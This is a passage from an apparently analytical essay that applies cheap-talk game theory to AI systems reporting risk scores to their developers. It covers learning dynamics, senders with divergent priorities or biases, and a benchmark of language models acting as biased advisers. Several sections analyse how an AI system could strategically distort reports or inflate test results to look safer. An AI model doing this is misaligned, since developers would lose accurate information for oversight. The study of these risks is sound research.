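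That false belief can do harm that the loss function here leaves out. The departure worsens the estimate of θ2 to improve the estimate of θ1. In the state (2, 0), the estimate for the second safeguard is off by 1.6, whereas an accurate total would have left it off by 1. Both sides accept this because they share the same priorities and give the cyber safeguard four times as much weight. Someone who used the same report only to decide how much human approval to require would be worse off.

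The damage can be greater when the score has a second use. Suppose the developer also publishes the reported totals so that customers can compare systems. Systems in the states (2, −2) and (−2, 2) both have a true total of 0, but the first reports 2.4 and the second reports −2.4. Customers would see a large difference in total risk where there is none. The shared preferences cover the choice of safeguards, and a system that optimises for that choice alone can make the score misleading for every other purpose.

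For this reason, a developer may sensibly prefer a system that reports the agreed total even when a different number would lead to better safeguards. In this example, reporting the agreed total raises the expected loss by 0.9, but the score keeps the same meaning for everyone who reads it. The developer can avoid the increase by asking the system to report θ1 as well as the total. The developer can then work out both quantities, and the system has no reason to distort either number.

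A developer who can measure the true quantities in some cases can also check why the system departs from the agreed score, by estimating how strongly the reported number depends on each quantity. In this example, a ratio of 4 to 1 matches the developer's own priorities, and a ratio of 1 to 4 shows that the system has different ones. The size of the departure isn't enough to tell these two systems apart. The first system's number differs from the true total by 0.6(θ1 − θ2), which averages zero and is typically about 0.85. A system with the opposite priorities, 1 and 4, would report (2θ1 + 8θ2)/5, which differs from the true total by just as much. A developer who took that second number for the total would have an expected loss of 5.2, which is more than the loss of 5 from no report at all.

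## How the two sides settle on what the score means

A developer who takes the report of 3.2 in state (2, 0) for an accurate total can learn to read it better, and the system can then adjust its formula. These adjustments can lead both sides to the best linear score even if neither knows it in advance, but they can also leave them with a poor code or a misunderstanding.

### Adjusting in turn

In the four-to-one example, a system that is asked for the total reports m = (8θ1 + 2θ2)/5. A developer who works out this formula, or estimates it from past cases, switches to safeguards of a1 = 0.59m and a2 = 0.15m. In the state (2, 0), the report is still 3.2, but the safeguards are now 1.88 and 0.47, and the loss falls from 3.2 to 0.28.

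The system's best reply to this new reading has coefficients in the ratio 16 to 1, and each further round multiplies the ratio by four.

| System's coefficients, θ1 to θ2 | Expected loss before the developer relearns | Expected loss after the developer relearns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | – | 2.50 |
| 4 to 1 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 16 to 1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 64 to 1 | 1.003 | 1.001 |

The expected loss falls at every step, whichever side changes its rule. Both sides bear the same loss, and each could keep its old rule, so neither would make a change that raised the loss.

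Individual states can still get worse when the developer relearns what the score means. In the state (0, 2), the loss is 5 with an accurate total and 3.2 when the system departs from it, but it rises to 4.4 when the developer relearns. The score increasingly reflects skill (θ1), so it conveys less about a system with average skill and unusual initiative.

This procedure is *power iteration*, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying almost any starting vector by the matrix. Here the developer's reply multiplies the coefficients by the covariances, Σ, and the system's reply multiplies them by the priorities, W. In units that make every priority equal to 1, one full round multiplies the coefficients by M, the matrix whose leading eigenvector is the best linear score.

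How fast the two sides settle depends on the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues. With priorities of 4 and 1, the ratio of the coefficients passes 100 to 1 in four rounds. With priorities of 1.1 and 1, that takes 49 rounds, but the choice of score then matters little, because the best score has a loss of 1 and the worst has a loss of 1.1.

If the two sides start with θ2 alone, they never leave it, and the loss stays at 4. If the starting score also includes θ1 with a coefficient of 0.01, the expected losses after each relearning are 4.00, 4.00, 3.93, 3.13, 1.40 and 1.03. Anyone who watched only the first three rounds would probably conclude that the score had settled.

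*Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) proposes a test for one-dimensional games that separates these cases. An equilibrium is stable if repeated best replies lead back to it from any nearby starting point. By this test, θ1 is stable and θ2 isn't. A developer who estimates the reading from a limited number of cases will almost never get a coefficient of exactly zero, so ordinary estimation error should be enough to move the two sides away from θ2.

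A developer who still expects to end up with the least useful score has little reason to ask for just one number. In the example, the first number would be worth 1 and the second would add 4. If the developer values the time to read each number at 2, one number isn't worth reading, but two are. At 3 per number, neither one nor two is worth it. Lipnowski and Ravid find that, in general, a receiver who expects the worst equilibrium listens to everything or to nothing.

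### Codes that are equally good

Even when both sides care only about θ1, they still have to agree on the direction of the scale. Reporting −θ1 is as good as reporting θ1, and a start with a slightly negative coefficient on θ1 leads to reporting −θ1. If the system reports −θ1 and the developer takes it for θ1, the first safeguard moves the wrong way every time. The expected loss is then 17, compared with 5 for no report.

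If only one side changes its rule, this mistake disappears in a single step. If both change at the same moment, the system switches to θ1 just as the developer starts reading the scale in reverse, so their rules are as mismatched as before, and this could repeat indefinitely. The guarantee that the loss never rises holds only when the two sides take turns.

The two sides can't settle what the score means through the score itself. In Lipnowski and Ravid's model, the receiver decides how to interpret messages before seeing one, so the sender can't use a message to change what the receiver thinks it is about.

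The philosopher David Lewis introduced sender-receiver games in 1969 to study this kind of problem. In his example, a church sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns to tell Paul Revere whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Six codes give each signal a different meaning, and any of them works perfectly if both men use it. Lewis argued that people coordinate through prior agreement, through precedent, or because one option stands out, as recounted in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017).

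Most people would expect a higher risk score to mean more risk, so the score's direction has an obvious default. No ratio of coefficients is obvious in the same way. Noise can narrow the choice somewhat. According to *Effects of noise on the grammar of language*, efficient codes under noise assign the most distant messages to the most distant states, so a garbled message does less harm. That favours an ordered scale over a shuffled one, but it doesn't settle which direction the scale should run.

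### Languages that evolve

Lewis explained why people keep to a code once they have one, but not how they acquire it. To study that, evolutionary game theorists imagine a population in which more successful rules spread. A rule is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of newcomers with a different rule always does worse and dies out. Wärneryd (1993), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Evolutionary Stability*, studied players with identical interests who don't know in advance whether they will speak or listen. He found that only meaningful communication is evolutionarily stable.

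Shared goals don't guarantee that a population eventually develops a good language, because it can also settle on a rule with a weaker kind of stability. A rule is *neutrally stable* if newcomers can't drive it out, though some may survive alongside it. Wärneryd showed that perfect codes are also the only neutrally stable ones if everyone in the population uses the same rule. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, showed that this result fails for mixed populations.

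Suppose people use the signals A, B and C to tell one another which of three equally likely events has happened. For the first event, some send A and others send B, and everyone understands both. For the second and third events, everyone sends C, so listeners have to guess. Communication succeeds two times out of three. A newcomer could use B only for the third event, and two such newcomers would understand each other perfectly. But nearly everyone they meet takes B to mean the first event, so the newcomers do worse than their neighbours and their improved way of signalling disappears.

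The working-paper version, *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (2006), gives the exact conditions for such a trap. An equilibrium language can be neutrally stable even if one signal covers several events or several signals cover one event. It can't be neutrally stable if two or more events share the same two or more signals, or if a signal is unused and there is an event that listeners never infer. In the last case, a newcomer can start using the unused signal for that event without losing anything.

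One developer and one system can replace a poor scoring code by agreeing on a new one. A risk scale shared by many companies, auditors and AI systems would be harder to fix. If one grade covered two very different conditions, the first company to split that grade would mostly confuse its readers.

### When the sender is a learning algorithm

Learning from rewards is a closer model of how AI systems learn than natural selection is. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) models the sender as a *Q-learning* algorithm, a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every pair of state and message. After each round, it moves the estimate for the pair it just used a little towards the payoff it received. It favours messages with high estimates and occasionally picks one at random.

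The state is one of K evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and there are as many messages as states. The receiver knows the algorithm's current rule and always responds with the average state given that message. Both sides have quadratic losses, which are identical in the first part of the analysis.

Babbling doesn't last in this setting. Suppose the algorithm sends every message equally often in every state, then by chance sends one slightly more often in state 0.8. When the receiver gets that message, it shifts its action slightly towards 0.8. The message now earns a higher reward in that state and a lower one in states far away, so the algorithm sends it more often in state 0.8 and less often in the distant states. This increases the initial difference until the message carries information about the state.

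The algorithm doesn't necessarily learn full disclosure. If the randomness is small enough, Calvano and colleagues prove that any code it settles on groups only consecutive states under the same message, gives the middle state messages that no other state shares, and has neighbouring groups that differ in size by at most one state. With 21 states, the worst such code has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle. Its loss is 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 without a report, so the learned code delivers at least 98 percent of the benefit of full disclosure. As K grows, this minimum approaches 100 percent.

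All 1,000 simulations from each of two starting points converged. The algorithm achieved 98.0 to 99.5 percent of the benefit when it started from babbling and 98.5 to 99.7 percent when it started from full disclosure. In the second case, it had therefore unlearned part of a perfect code.

The algorithm's own experiments make its extreme messages less precise. The receiver knows that any message might have been sent at random as an experiment, so it responds a little more cautiously, closer to the average. In states far from the average, the algorithm learns to compensate by exaggerating, and several extreme states end up sharing one message. In the worst code for 21 states, the outermost groups of states account for two thirds of the remaining loss. These losses are small, but they fall on the unusual states, which a developer may care about most.

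Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always led to full disclosure in the simulations. But the same slow schedule lowered the sender's payoff when the two sides' preferences differed, so a designer who isn't sure whether they match can't assume that a slow schedule is best.

When the two sides' preferences differ by a bias of more than half the distance between neighbouring states, the algorithm never settles on a fixed language. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it pooled the highest states under one message and kept changing its messages for the rest. In each lower state, it learned to send the message for a higher one, until a message fell out of use and it began using that message for states near the middle. Still, both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game. The receiver could follow the changes because the model assumes that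 the receiver always knows the current rule, which a human reader might find very difficult.

Choosing among equally good labels was easier. When Calvano and colleagues added a small penalty for departing from literal meaning, or included some receivers who take messages at face value, the algorithm picked the natural vocabulary. This is encouraging for a score with an obvious scale, but the result doesn't carry over directly to a score that condenses two quantities, because the algorithm had one quantity to report and enough messages to report it exactly.

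### People without a common code

Laboratory experiments show how quickly people with shared interests can create a code. In a 1998 experiment, Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle had six senders and six receivers play for 20 periods, with new random pairs each period. The sender saw which of two equally likely states had occurred and sent A or B. If the receiver chose the right one of two actions, the sender and receiver each had a 70 percent chance of winning a dollar; otherwise they got nothing. All the players also saw the states and messages from earlier periods.

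| Period | Successful communication |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 88% |
| 20 | 95% |

These are averages over 15 groups, 11 of which communicated perfectly in the last period. The groups started at the level of guessing and learned the code gradually, though Blume, Lai and Lim point out that the senders could have broken the tie almost at once by sending, for each state, the message used most often for it so far.

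Without the shared history, learning was much weaker over the same 20 periods. Bruner, O'Connor, Rubin and Huttegger gave players no history but more time. Players saw only what happened in their own pair in the current round. With two equally likely states, the success rate reached about 80 percent by round 60. When one state was much more common than the other, four of eight sessions failed to produce a full code. With three states, only three of ten sessions produced one, although communication generally improved over time. A risk score might have to cover far more than three conditions.

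Reinhard Selten and Massimo Warglien gave fixed pairs of players a harder task. Over 60 periods, each player assigned strings of letters to geometric figures, and both earned money when their strings for a randomly drawn figure matched. The sender also paid a small fee for each letter. Players developed a common code in 42 percent of cases. Pairs did better when one player led and the other adapted than when both adjusted at once, much as the calculation with the reversed scale would suggest.

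A code that works well for one group can slow down newcomers. Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer asked pairs of students to identify office pictures as quickly as possible, and over 20 rounds long descriptions shrank to a word or two. One pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who had taught them both. The experimenters then merged pairs, so that a listener from one had to follow a speaker from another. Identification times rose sharply, then fell over the next ten rounds but never returned to their earlier level. Part of the slowdown may have come from one speaker having to serve two listeners, but the newcomer clearly had no way to know which picture "Uday Rao" meant.

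Conversation helps the two sides agree on what a score means. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that speakers came to use shorter descriptions when listeners could talk back. A developer who receives only a number has no such exchange, so it may be worth asking the system what went into the number.

### A retrained model and an old reading

Suppose a developer retrains its model but keeps interpreting the score as before. This does no harm if the training rewards good safeguards under the interpretation the developer actually uses. In the four-to-one example, the developer's expected loss still falls from 2.5 to 1.6, but not further to 1.18.

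Relearning needs little data. If the developer can measure the true state of 20 representative systems and compare it with their scores, the reading estimated from that comparison brings the expected loss to about 1.24. This one check gives almost all of the available improvement, though accurate measurements of a system's tendencies may be hard to get.

If the model instead learned its scoring formula with another reader, such as a simulated developer or a different team, the formula may fit an interpretation of the score that nobody in the company uses.

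| What the system reports | What the developer takes it for | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| θ1 | θ1 | 1 |
| θ1 | The total | 2.25 |
| The total | The total | 2.5 |
| The total | θ1 | 5 |
| −θ1 | θ1 | 17 |

If a developer has read the score as θ1 for years and then gets a model that reports the total, they do no better than with no report. They can't tell from the number alone that its meaning has changed.

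Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication may become less informative if the receiver adapts more slowly than the algorithm. The algorithm would then correct for behaviour that had already changed, and the language might even collapse into babbling. With shared preferences, this can't happen as long as the system responds to the developer's current reading of its reports, because each correction lowers their common loss. It can happen if training takes months and the reading changes in the meantime. For example, a developer might read a risk scale backwards while the next model is in training, and the model would learn to reverse its reports. If the developer corrected the mistake just before release, the two corrections would cancel out, and the expected loss would be 17. The developer can avoid this by keeping the same reading until the new model has reported on systems whose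 true state is known.

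## When priorities or goals differ

Retraining can change a model's preferences as well as the formula it uses. A system might prefer the same safeguards as its developer in every state but rank the severity of errors differently, or it might prefer different safeguards.

A disagreement about how to weigh errors does no harm under full disclosure. If the system can report every quantity, both sides get the action they agree is ideal, and no errors remain. The disagreement matters only when the report has fewer numbers than the state has dimensions.

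### What the sender can credibly report

Lipnowski and Ravid study this case using a state with n dimensions and a message with k numbers, where k is smaller than n. Before the message arrives, the receiver chooses a direction for each number, then moves the action in that direction in proportion to the number. They call each direction an *issue*. With two budgets to set, one number could move the first budget alone, both budgets together, or one up and the other down.

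The receiver has to use every number, which rules out babbling. Lipnowski and Ravid defend this assumption by arguing that ignoring a number is fragile. If there is any chance that the receiver will have to use the number, the sender has a reason to make it informative, which gives the receiver a reason to pay attention to it.

Their main result is that the sender can credibly report an issue only if it meets two conditions:

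- It is statistically unrelated to the issues left out of the report.
- It is separable from them in the sender's priorities, meaning that the sender's loss has no term that multiplies an error on a reported issue by an error on an omitted one.

If errors on the two kinds of issue compound, the sender will distort the report to offset an error on an omitted issue. Correlation between the issues gives the sender a similar reason to distort, as their example of a school board shows. The board must decide on curriculum and staffing, and the head of the teachers' union knows the best decision on both. The board puts a weight of 98 on curriculum errors and 2 on staffing errors, while the union head cares almost only about staffing. Both ideal decisions have a variance of 1, and we can set the correlation between them at 0.5.

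If the union head agrees to report the ideal curriculum, the board also uses her report to set staffing at half the reported number, its guess of the ideal. She therefore reports twice the ideal staffing instead and gets exactly the staffing she wants. She can credibly report either the ideal staffing or the part of the ideal curriculum that staffing doesn't predict, θ1 − θ2/2. The second report doesn't affect the board's staffing decision, so she gains nothing by distorting it. The second report removes 73.5 of the board's loss of 100, while the staffing report removes 26.5. An honest report of the ideal curriculum would have removed 98.5.

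In general, the sender's priorities and the covariances determine one set of n issues that are mutually unrelated and separable. These are the eigenvector scores from the shared-preferences case, calculated with the sender's priorities. The sender can credibly report any k of them, so with ten quantities and three reported numbers, there are 120 equilibria.

The receiver's priorities don't affect this set, because they don't change how the receiver reads a report. A developer who cares almost only about cyberattack can't get a better report on it just by caring more.

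### The owner and the manager

Lipnowski and Ravid's main example is a firm's owner who must set budgets for two products. The ideal budgets, θ1 and θ2, are independent with a variance of 1, measured as departures from what the owner expected. Only the manager knows them, and the owner has time for one number. The owner's loss from budget errors e1 and e2 is 98e1² + 2e2². The manager's loss is the one from the earlier two-product example, 3e1² + 3e2² + 2e1e2, which is the same as

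2(e1 + e2)² + (e1 − e2)²

The manager therefore cares separately about the total and the difference, and more about the total. These are the two issues she can credibly report.

Payoffs in this example measure how much of the loss a report removes, so the owner's payoff is 0 with no report and 100 with full disclosure. The owner learns half of what there is to know about each budget from a report of the total, so the payoff is 49 + 1 = 50. Reporting the difference also gives a payoff of 50. If the manager shared the owner's priorities, she could report θ1, for a payoff of 98, or θ2, for a payoff of 2.

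The owner would obviously like this manager to report θ1 too. If he used her report for the first budget only, she would send θ1 + θ2/3, as the earlier section found for a system with this loss. When the system and the developer shared the loss, adjustments like this helped both of them. Here they hurt the owner:

| What the manager reports | Owner's payoff before relearning | Owner's payoff after relearning |
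|---|---|---|
| θ1 | – | 98 |
| θ1 + 0.33θ2 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| θ1 + 0.60θ2 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| θ1 + 0.78θ2 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
| θ1 + θ2 (the limit) | – | 50 |

Each time the owner learns to read the new report, he gains a little. But his new reading also gives the manager more influence over the second budget, and her next adjustment takes away far more than he gained.

A complete reversal of priorities can place fewer limits on what the two sides can discuss. Suppose the developer's priorities are 4 and 1, the system's are 1 and 4, and the two quantities are independent with unit variance. Both sides treat θ1 and θ2 as separate issues, so reporting θ1 alone is an equilibrium. The developer's loss is 1, the same as with shared priorities. But this equilibrium is unstable. If the score includes even a little of θ2, repeated adjustments lead to a report of θ2 alone, and the developer's loss rises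 to 4.

### Closer priorities and the worst case

The owner's payoffs from the two issues always add up to 100, because together the issues reveal both budgets. An issue that tells him more about the first product must leave the other issue telling him less about it. The table shows what happens as the manager's two issues move away from the owner's:

| Issues the manager can report | Owner's better equilibrium | Owner's worse equilibrium |
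|---|---|---|
| θ1 or θ2 | 98 | 2 |
| θ1 + θ2/4 or θ2 − θ1/4 | 92.4 | 7.6 |
| θ1 + θ2/2 or θ2 − θ1/2 | 78.8 | 21.2 |
| θ1 + θ2 or θ2 − θ1 | 50 | 50 |

A manager who divides the decision the way the owner does can talk clearly about what matters most to the owner or about what matters least, while a manager who mixes the two products can't give the owner either extreme. Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general version of this. They define when one sender's issues are closer to the receiver's than another's, and show that the closer sender's best equilibrium is at least as good for the receiver, and its worst at least as bad, whatever weights the receiver puts on his issues.

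The trade-off is less strict when the number of reported issues isn't exactly half the total. A second example adds a third product, to which the owner and the manager both give a weight of 1,000. If the manager still thinks of the first two products as a total and a difference, the owner's best outcome is 1,000, which he gets when the manager reports the third budget, and his worst is 50. With a manager who shares all his priorities, the best outcome is also 1,000 but the worst is 2. A receiver who worries about reaching the wrong equilibrium may therefore prefer a sender who agrees with him on the top priority and mixes the minor ones together.

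This concern matters to an AI developer only if the worse equilibrium could actually occur. A developer who can ask for a particular quantity, and occasionally check that the score tracks it, has much less reason to want a system with different priorities.

### How many numbers are worth hearing

Suppose the owner expects the best equilibrium. If the manager's issues are the total and the difference, each number is worth 50 to him. If she shares his priorities, the first is worth 98 and the second 2. The owner's choice then depends on what each number costs him:

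| Cost per number | Total-and-difference manager | Manager with the owner's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two numbers, net payoff 98 | Two numbers, net payoff 98 |
| 25 | Two numbers, net payoff 50 | One number, net payoff 73 |
| 60 | No numbers, net payoff 0 | One number, net payoff 38 |

Closer priorities can therefore make the owner listen less or more, depending on the cost. At a cost of 25, he can skip the second number from a manager who shares his priorities, because the first covers almost everything he cares about. At a cost of 60, only that manager is worth listening to.

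An owner who expects the worst equilibrium will again listen to either everything or nothing. He compares the cost with the average value of an issue. That average is 50 for every possible manager, so he gains nothing by finding one with closer priorities.

### What the receiver gains by committing

The owner can stop the report from sliding towards the total by committing in advance to how he will use it. Lipnowski and Ravid suppose that he commits to using it only for the first budget and leaving the second at its expected level. The manager still reports θ1 + θ2/3, but the process stops there, and the owner's payoff is 784/9, or about 87.1, instead of 50.

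The owner can do better than that rule by committing to change the second budget by −1/3 of a unit for every unit he adds to the first. Under the old rule, the manager inflated her report when the second product needed more money, because a larger first budget brought the total closer to its ideal. Now inflating the report also takes money from the second product. For small changes, the two effects cancel, so she reports θ1 truthfully. The owner's payoff is 98 from the first budget minus 2/9 for the needless changes to the second, or about 97.8.

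Once the owner has her report of θ1, he would like to break the rule and leave the second budget alone, for a very small gain of 2/9. But if she expects him to do that, she goes back to reporting θ1 + θ2/3, and he loses almost half of what he could have had.

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that the receiver strictly gains from commitment for almost every pair of priorities. The sender gains much less, because her best plan is again an equilibrium even without commitment, so committing only lets her choose which equilibrium the two sides play. A developer whose system has different priorities may therefore do better with a fixed table that turns each score into safeguards than with a flexible interpretation. But the developer must know the system's priorities, because the table has to account for how the system will respond.

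### When the ideal actions differ

Suppose the system wants different safeguards from its developer even when it knows the state exactly. With one quantity, a constant bias b limits the system to reporting unequal intervals. With several quantities, the direction of the bias matters as well as its size.

Sarıtaş and colleagues give an example on the unit square. The system's preferred level for the first safeguard is 0.3 higher than the developer's, but they agree about the second. With a bias this large, the system can't credibly report anything about θ1, not even which of two intervals it falls in. It can still report θ2 exactly, and the developer's loss is 0.083, the same as with an exact report of either quantity under shared preferences.

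In Lipnowski and Ravid's model, the sender can report an issue only if the two earlier conditions hold and she has no bias on it. If θ1 and θ2 are independent quantities with unit variance, and a system weighs both errors equally and wants both safeguards tighter by the same amount, its bias affects the total but cancels out of the difference. The system can therefore report θ1 − θ2 exactly, however large its bias is, which halves the developer's loss.

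This result depends on the equal weights. If the system weighs the errors 4 to 1, its separable issues are θ1 and θ2, and it is biased on both, so it cannot credibly report any exact single number. Lipnowski and Ravid note that, for most sender priorities, no choice of issues meets all the conditions. Coarser reports may still work, because their model allows only readings proportional to the message.

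A system can also differ from its developer in how strongly it thinks a safeguard should respond. Munif and colleagues study a sender who wants the action to be a times the state, and who can commit to a reporting rule. Let u be the developer's estimate of the state. Apart from a constant, the sender's expected loss is

(1 − 2a) × E[u²]

A more informative report makes E[u²] larger. The sender wants it as large as possible if a is above 1/2, so it reveals everything, and it reveals nothing if a is below 1/2. Under a constant bias, by contrast, a sender who can commit always chooses full disclosure. With several quantities, the sender may reveal some directions and hide others. For example, suppose θ1 and θ2 are independent with equal variances. A system that wants the full response to θ1 but only 30 percent of the response to θ2 would commit to reporting θ1 exactly and hiding θ2.

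### Rankings and second opinions

A biased sender can often credibly say which of two quantities is larger even when it can't credibly report either one. *Comparative Cheap Talk*, by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, gives the example of a professor who exaggerates every student's ability. Employers can't trust the professor's claim that a particular student is excellent, but they may believe the professor's ranking, because praising one student more means praising another less.

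On the unit square, suppose the system wants both safeguards higher by the same amount b, and says only which quantity is larger. The developer then expects the larger quantity to be 2/3 and the smaller to be 1/3. If the system reversed the ranking, the developer would still set one safeguard at 2/3 and the other at 1/3, but for the wrong quantities, so the system has no reason to lie. The ranking reduces the loss from 0.167 to 0.111, whatever the value of b. The developer does better with a separate interval report for each quantity when b is below about 0.19, and with the ranking when b is above that.

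Rankings become more useful as the number of quantities grows. For N independent quantities, each uniform between 0 and 1, a complete ranking leaves 2/(N + 1) of the original loss. That is two thirds with two quantities, 18 percent with ten and 4 percent with fifty.

This calculation assumes that the quantities are independent. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider an analyst who ranks stocks whose values all depend partly on the direction of the market. With enough stocks, the ranking shows how each one compares with the rest but nothing about the market as a whole. Similarly, a system that wanted all its safeguards looser could credibly tell its developer which of its tendencies was most dangerous without revealing anything about how dangerous it was overall.

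The ranked quantities also have to be comparable. If the system is much more biased about one quantity than the others, the developer has good reason to doubt its place in the ranking. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that comparisons generally remain credible under small asymmetries, and that the sender can sometimes adjust for a known bias, for instance by saying whether 2θ1 is above θ2. They also describe Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin's finding that, with asymmetries and correlation, a large enough bias can make informative cheap talk impossible.

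A developer with more than one adviser can do much better. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that when the state has several dimensions, two or more senders can generically reveal all of it, however large their conflict with the receiver. For example, suppose one system is biased only about the cyber safeguard and another only about the autonomy safeguard, and both weigh the two errors separately. The developer asks the first system for θ2 and the second for θ1. Each report affects only the safeguard on which that system has no bias, so both systems report truthfully and the developer learns both values. Two copies of the same model wouldn't help in this way, because they would have the same bias.

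### A score that discourages distortion

So far, no score has done better than full disclosure, but a score can do better when the sender can alter the facts that go into it. For example, a borrower can spread spending over several credit cards to lower a measure that credit scores use, without becoming less likely to default. Ball (2024), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, finds the score that gives the most accurate decisions when people respond to it in this way.

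In Ball's model, an intermediary observes several features of the sender, combines them into a score by a rule fixed in advance, and shows the receiver only the score. The receiver wants its decision to match the sender's quality, while the sender always wants a higher decision and can raise each feature at a cost. This isn't cheap talk, because distorting the features is costly and the sender doesn't write the report. The setup is closer to an outside evaluator testing an AI system that would like to look safer than it is.

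Suppose the system's true safety has a variance of 1 and the evaluator runs two tests. The first measures safety with independent noise of variance 1, and the system can't influence it. The second would measure safety perfectly if systems didn't distort it, but they can raise their results, some more easily than others. If the developer's decision puts a weight of β on the second test, each system raises its result by β times its ability to distort. Let this ability have a variance of 2 and be unrelated to safety. If every system had the same ability, the developer could subtract the expected distortion.

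These are the outcomes when the developer sees both results, sees only the best linear score, or can commit to a linear decision rule:

| What the developer relies on | Weight on test 1 | Weight on test 2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test results | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| The best score | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.236 |
| A decision rule fixed in advance | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.230 |

The score puts less weight on the second test, which systems can distort, so they distort it less and it becomes more accurate. A developer who saw both results would notice this improvement and raise the second test's weight to 0.57. Systems would anticipate that and distort the test more, until the weight settled at 0.50. With only the score, the developer can't separate the two results and so can't raise the weight. The extra weight on the first test keeps the score correct on average.

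Ball proves that, in almost all cases, the best linear score is strictly better than disclosing every feature. When the errors in the features are uncorrelated, the score underweights a feature more if people differ more in their ability to distort it. Surprisingly, the score also underweights a feature more if its undistorted value is more informative about quality.

This is consistent with the rule that full disclosure is at least as good as any score, because that rule takes the state as given, whereas Ball's receiver never sees the undistorted features. The gain in the example is only about 6 percent, and it disappears if the evaluator later publishes the separate results and systems know that it will.

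### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models in the one-quantity game with a constant bias. Each model received a state between 0 and 1, the bias b and the payoff rule, and then sent a single message. The researchers set b to 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 and used 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. They collected 39,569 responses.

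Four of the eight models were reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Llama broke the required format so often that the pooled results exclude it.

At zero bias, every model reported the state exactly. With a positive bias, the models reported a precise number, the state plus their bias, rather than an interval. For example, with a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, the typical report was 0.62. Prompts that stressed honesty and prompts that told the model to maximise its own payoff gave nearly the same results.

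Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how informative the messages were by dividing the range of states into 20 equal bins and calculating what fraction of the uncertainty about the bin a message removed. A value of 1 means full disclosure, and 0 means babbling.

| Bias | Information in the best partition | Information in the models' messages | Sender's loss under the partition | Models' median loss |
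|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

These reports are informative but not strictly honest. The stated number is wrong whenever the bias is positive, but the error is constant, so a developer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state. A developer who takes the report at face value has a loss of b², which is still less than the loss under the partition. Human players in similar experiments also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

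The models' losses are calculated with a statistical receiver that had learned to correct the reports by training on pairs of messages and true states. With that receiver, a model does better by revealing the state than by naming an interval, so the results don't show that the models gave up any advantage to be truthful. In the theory, exact reporting breaks down because the sender responds to the correction, which the models had no chance to do.

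Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the best partition has. The reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, while the other four models almost never did. When the prompt gave an impossibly high number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true partition in 9 to 35 percent of messages, and no other model did so in more than 2 percent. Some models could thus produce the vaguer reports, or at least recall the formula for them, but only when prompted.

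The original analysis program failed to detect this ability. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-interval partition in 80 percent of its messages, but the program classified it as using only two categories. The program had parsed "Interval 7" as the number 7 and an interval starting at 0.51 as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. The researchers found the mistake by checking the messages directly.

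The result at zero bias supports the basic prediction that a sender with shared preferences will report truthfully, but the conditions were easy. The model got its preferences from a prompt, had been told the state, and needed only one number to report it. The benchmark didn't test whether a model would keep to an agreed score when it had to condense two quantities into one.

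## How well AI capability and risk fit on one scale

A single score loses little information if the quantities it summarizes rise and fall together. Most of the evidence on whether they do in AI systems comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks marked in a set way. Researchers have collected many models' results on many benchmarks and calculated how much of the variation lies along one dimension.

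### One strong dimension across models

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks, which range from graduate-level science questions to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the total variance.

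To turn this share into a loss, suppose a developer sets one safeguard for each of the twelve abilities, the right setting rises in proportion to the benchmark score, and an error of one standard deviation is equally bad for every ability. Suppose also that the developer knows the correlations and has a quadratic loss. With each ability scaled to a variance of 1, the loss without a report is 12. The best linear score reduces it by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, 9.53, leaving 2.47, or 21 percent. A second score would reduce it by another 0.91, leaving 13 percent.

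The formula for equally correlated quantities gives almost the same answer, 19 percent, from the average correlation alone.

Other analyses found a weaker common dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75 percent of the variance, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the first component explains only about half. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to all four analyses.

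| Analysis | Data | Variance on the first dimension | Loss left by the best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 21% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | about 25% |
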